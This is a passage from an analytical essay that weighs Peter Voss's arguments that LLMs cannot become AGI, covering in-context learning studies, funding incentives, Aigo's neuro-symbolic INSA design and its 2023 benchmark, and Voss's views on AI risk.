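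There is less evidence on metacognition. Jovanovic and Voss cite a study in which 20 models were considerably worse than people at identifying questions they couldn't answer. This supports Voss's view of the models of that time, but the study is older than Astra, so it can't show whether the gap remains.

### Does learning within a context count?

Astra learned its games without changing its weights. It kept everything it worked out in its notes and stored reasoning, and would have to start again if those were deleted. If this counts as learning, LLMs already do much of what Voss says they can't. But if learning requires a lasting change to the model, a system with fixed weights fails his definition however well it scores.

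Voss's definition doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't mention weights. It is harder for him to insist on them because his own design keeps its knowledge in a database that it updates as it goes. He can still object that an LLM with a memory file keeps its notes in one place and nearly all of its understanding in another. Jovanovic and Voss cite a study that gives this objection some technical support. It found that prompting and similar methods can't change how a model distributes its attention over a text, so they may fail on tasks that need a new pattern of attention. Notes may therefore help a model use the abilities it has without giving it ones it lacks.

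For many facts, though, putting them in the prompt works better than retraining the model. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact in the prompt, the unmodified model answered 91% of questions correctly under lenient marking, far more than the retrained models did after being trained on twenty facts.

The harder part is choosing what to put in the context window as experience builds up. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested four models on a mixed stream of 398 problems, 97 of them customer-service conversations for a bank. Keeping everything in one long shared history hardly helped, and it made one model slightly worse. This bears out Voss's complaint that material in the context window isn't properly organised. The models did much better when a separate program sorted past experience into groups and supplied only the relevant group.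 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 out of 1 with no memory of earlier problems, 0.17 with the single history and 0.46 with the sorted memory.

It seems more sensible to judge learning by what a system can do later than by where it stores the lesson. An employer wants to know whether a new worker will still remember the refund policy next month and be able to apply it to a case the manual doesn't cover. By that standard, the sorted memory let GPT-5.6 Sol learn on the job, although the model still earned less than half of the available score.

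## What does Voss say drives the hype, and how does his own project compare?

Voss thinks labs keep promising AGI from LLMs because their funding depends on the promise. He is probably right about this financial pressure, and he admits that his own company gave in to it. But an incentive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and Voss has a similar incentive because he is looking for investors in a rival design. The main published evidence for that design is a small test his company ran in 2023.

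### Papers, demos and funding rounds

In 2023, Voss and Jovanović blamed research habits as much as money. They argued that academics have a reason to publish papers rather than build systems, while companies need impressive demonstrations, or a victory over humans at some game, to secure more funding. Most teams try to beat the existing benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, and few try to change them. Voss and Jovanović thought an early AGI would do very badly on those tests because it would still be learning the basics, so a team working on the right problem would appear to be falling behind.

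This pressure leads to what Voss and Jovanović call the "Narrow AI Trap". Suppose a team building a general learner has to show results in three months. The Engineers can raise the system's score fastest by working out the solution themselves and building it in, but this doesn't make the system any better at solving problems on its own. They think even a well-funded team with a good theory needs discipline to avoid this, since people naturally want to show as much progress as possible in the shortest time.

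Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes something similar in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He says a supply chain of companies builds practice environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, this is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. That is a little too simple, because a lab could train Excel skills for this year's customers while still expecting to solve on-the-job learning later. But Patel's account suggests that the trap isn't just Voss's excuse for being behind.

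In 2026 Voss said on the interview show the Boom Room (transcript on FindTube) that the labs know AGI needs incremental learning and that LLMs can't do it, but can't put the two together when "their next funding round depends on not connecting the dots". He said stock options have the same effect on employees. He called most investors "sheep" who buy whatever is going up and hope to get out in time. In his view, companies with billions in cash, such as Meta, join in because they are afraid of losing the race and don't know of an alternative.

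Voss compares the result to the dotcom bubble. In *Why Generative AI is a Technological Dead End*, Keen, who hosted Voss on the podcast Keen On America, reports that Voss called generative AI a classic mania, like Dutch tulips or Japanese real estate, that will burst with devastating consequences.

The dotcom comparison is less helpful to Voss than it sounds. Many internet companies failed after 2000, but the internet wasn't a dead end. Investors can overpay for a technology that works, so neither a crash in AI shares nor a continuing boom would show whether LLMs can become AGI.

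### Is virtually nobody working on AGI?

Voss also told the Boom Room that he had recently written an article on why virtually nobody is working on AGI. He said there was good evidence for this, then argued that labs refuse to connect the dots. His 2023 paper with Jovanović contains a version of the claim that is easier to check. He and Jovanović write that only a tiny number of the tens of thousands of AI researchers are directly working on AGI, "by their own admission or by objective analysis", though they give no count. Their objective analysis tests whether the work is a step in a detailed plan for AGI.

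That is a strange way to decide who is working on AGI. It would exclude the inventors of the transformer, who were trying to improve machine translation, even if their design proves to be a necessary part of AGI, and it would include anyone with a detailed enough plan, however bad. People are also clearly working on continual learning, the ability Voss considers most important. Hou and colleagues sort the work on continual learning in these models into three dimensions, each with several families of methods, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a benchmark for whether LLM agents learn from experience over long periods. Voss can say that these researchers have chosen a hopeless starting point, but it is much harder to say that they aren't working on AGI.

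### What the incentives can show

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, shares some of Voss's suspicion, though it has no rival architecture to sell. AI Now's *The AGI Mythology* describes today's consumer LLMs as brilliant marketing for the idea that huge advances are just around the corner, and says there is little proof of how far away AGI is. So it's reasonable to discount what a lab's chief executive says about AGI during a funding round. But finding out whether LLMs can retain what they learn requires experiments, and those show that Voss's "impossible" is too strong.

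Voss accuses the labs of bad faith, but he also says they openly acknowledge that incremental learning is essential. If so, the need for funding hasn't stopped them from naming a serious weakness in their own products. They haven't agreed that LLMs can never overcome it, but people at the labs may simply think he is wrong about that.

Money also hasn't stopped everyone from criticizing LLMs. Voss likes to quote the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who called them an "off-ramp" on the way to human-level AI while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Voss could fairly answer that Meta kept spending billions on them.

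It is less clear how his account explains the period when labs played the term down. Sam Altman said in 2025 that AGI wasn't a very useful term, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also distanced himself from it. If "AGI" brings in money, playing it down is odd. Perhaps they were lowering expectations before anybody could hold them to a promise, or had moved on to a grander word, as Voss suggests when he complains about talk of superintelligence. But if talking AGI up and talking it down both count as hype, his account can't be used to predict what a lab will say next. It works better as a claim about the labs' confidence in LLMs, which they maintained whatever they called the goal.

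OpenAI's retreat from the word didn't last. In July 2026 it released a voice model called GPT-Live-1 and promoted it as "one step closer to a truly accessible AGI" (Wright, 2026, *The Future Is Always Listening*). Using the term to sell a voice assistant is the kind of thing Voss criticizes. Two months later, Greg Brockman used the phrase "AGI era", and according to the AGI Society he added that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created.

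### How Aigo's design works

Voss's alternative is Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture (INSA), which he says "offers the direct path to AGI". It stores knowledge in a graph, a network of items joined by labelled links, and can update the graph after every input. If a user says that Tina wants a dog and a cat, such a system would link Tina to both animals. If the user then says that she only wants a cat, it would remove the link to the dog and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. This update requires no backpropagation or separate training run.

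Each item in the graph is also a vector, a list of numbers that describe its features. A bouncing ball might have one number for how often it bounces and another for how high. The system can compare these lists to find similar things and build broader categories, from Rover to dogs to animals. LLMs also use vectors, but Voss and Jovanović object that those vectors have a fixed length and reflect which words occur together rather than features of the real world.

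The "neuro-symbolic" in the name refers to both pattern matching, which copes with messy or partial input, and symbolic reasoning, which applies logic step by step. In INSA, both work on the same graph so that the system can switch between them constantly, as Voss thinks people do. Many designs would put them in separate modules.

All this requires a very fast graph. In a test by Voss and Jovanović, Aigo's database performed a million searches in 446 milliseconds, while Neo4j, a commercial graph database, took 747,017 milliseconds, about 1,670 times as long. Voss now says his database is a thousand times faster than any on the market, but the published figures cover only one competitor. Speed is also not evidence that the system can form useful concepts.

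The team teaches INSA roughly as one would teach a child, starting with the language and reasoning of a three-year-old. About half of the twelve staff write the lessons and tests. Voss calls them "AI psychologists", and they have backgrounds in fields such as linguistics and education. He expects the system to learn largely by itself once it reaches the level of an eight- to ten-year-old.

For now, the developers often retrain the system from scratch. They do this when they improve the algorithms or find a mistake in the early lessons, and they run more than 20,000 checks on its behaviour each time. This is a little awkward because Voss criticises LLMs for needing to be retrained. However, Voss says retraining his system takes between a few minutes and a couple of hours on one ordinary computer, which is far less time and hardware than training an LLM requires.

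### 419 statements and 737 questions

In late August 2023, Voss and Jovanović compared an earlier Aigo system with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Aigo started with a few thousand general concepts, such as "person", "red" and "small". The researchers gave each system 419 simple statements, some of which related to or corrected others, and then asked 737 questions. They counted an answer as correct if it was on topic, grammatical and based on the right information.

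| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Aigo | 88.89% |
| Claude 2 | 35.33% |
| GPT-4 | Less than 1% |

This result is decent evidence that Aigo could take in new facts and use them immediately, which LLMs of the time did poorly, but it isn't strong evidence for much else. GPT-4's score is so low that the test's set-up was probably the cause. The version tested had a context window of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and hundreds of questions and answers in one conversation would have overflowed it. Voss could say that this was the point, since a person doesn't forget the start of a long conversation. But context windows are far larger now, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

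No whole number of correct answers out of 737 gives Aigo's score, since 655 would be 88.87% and 656 would be 89.01%. The same is true of Claude 2's score. The researchers may have given partial credit or left out some questions.

Aigo's own people designed and marked the test, although they write in their paper that an external party should ideally develop such benchmarks to keep them from drifting towards what the system can already do. The test also doesn't measure whether a system can form new concepts or learn a job. And the 2023 Aigo system still relied on hand-written rules, which the company has since removed, so its score doesn't necessarily apply to INSA.

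There seems to be no independent evaluation of INSA. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, would be an obvious test because it requires little of the specialised knowledge that Voss says makes ordinary benchmarks unfair to an early AGI. By November 2026, ARC Prize had listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on it and Claude Fable 5.2 at about 98%. People would notice a good score from a small system that runs on one computer and was trained on a few million words.

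### In the trap "with eyes wide open"

Aigo has a better record as a business than as a research project. Voss says in *The Secret is Out* that the commercial version has brought in more than $100 million in enterprise revenue. The retailer 1-800-Flowers used to hire 3,000 temporary workers for the two weeks around Valentine's Day, and by his account Aigo automated 90% of the retailer's chat support.

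But the system didn't learn that job by reading the manuals. Aigo's staff entered the business rules and concepts by hand, at a cost of several hundred thousand dollars. By Voss's own standard, much of the intelligence was theirs. He is candid about this, and writes that the company stepped into the Narrow AI Trap "with eyes wide open" when it turned to call centres around 2019. His investors wanted a product sooner rather than later, as they had at an earlier company. The problem had come up before, in an older interview that Faggella titled *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*

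Voss's experience is good evidence that commercial pressure can divert a sincere AGI project from its goal. It also makes the labs' commercial work hard to treat as proof that they have no interest in AGI.

Since late 2024 the company has again focused on AGI. About a year later, Voss reported that the system had roughly the language and reasoning ability of a three- or four-year-old, after less than ten person-years of work. He said about 50 more people could bring it to adult level within 18 to 24 months. In the 2026 Boom Room interview he forecast that it would reach the level of a college graduate in about 18 months, "pending some additional funding".

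Neither deadline has passed, and the funding condition makes both forecasts hard to test, because Voss can blame a missed date on a lack of money. He also says that AGI could have been built 20 years ago with enough money and effort. His project's progress so far suggests caution. In 2023, he and Jovanović described a newly launched project to remove the rules, with "High School" ability as its first major stage. More than two years later, the rebuilt system was still working towards the level of a five-year-old. Selling to call centres took up part of that time, but that level is far below a STEM graduate's. In 18 to 24 months, 62 people could do about 93 to 124 person-years of work. Voss says that only engineering problems remain, but he gives no evidence that this much work would be enough to solve them.

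Voss needs investors to believe him. He told the Boom Room that he was looking for a partner for a series A, an early round of investment, and the Are We Here Yet Podcast (2025) advertised his appearance as an "opportunity to invest" with him. When the Boom Room's hosts asked what excited him most about the coming year, he said he hoped people would realise LLMs were an off-ramp and "seriously look for the alternative". He also said he had returned to AGI partly because the labs were pursuing it and there was now a real appetite for it, so the hype he complains about has helped to create a market for his own project.

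### Are LLMs harmful because they aren't smart enough?

Voss draws a reassuring conclusion about risk. When the Boom Room's hosts raised cases linking LLMs to violent crime and suicide, he said these problems arise because the systems "are not smart enough" and because companies optimise them to be agreeable and keep people engaged. In Agiledrop's *What's missing in today's artificial intelligence*, he likewise complained that current AI "doesn't know what it doesn't know". He calls the fear that AI will kill everyone "nonsense", arguing that an AGI wouldn't have the drives for survival and reproduction that evolution gave people. He may well be right about a chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user, but a system can do harm without meeting his definition of AGI. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether or not it learns in real time, and making it smarter could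 make it better at breaking in. Voss partly concedes that intelligence alone doesn't make a system safe when he says that developers will have to train a concern for human flourishing into an AGI, and that it matters which company gets there first.
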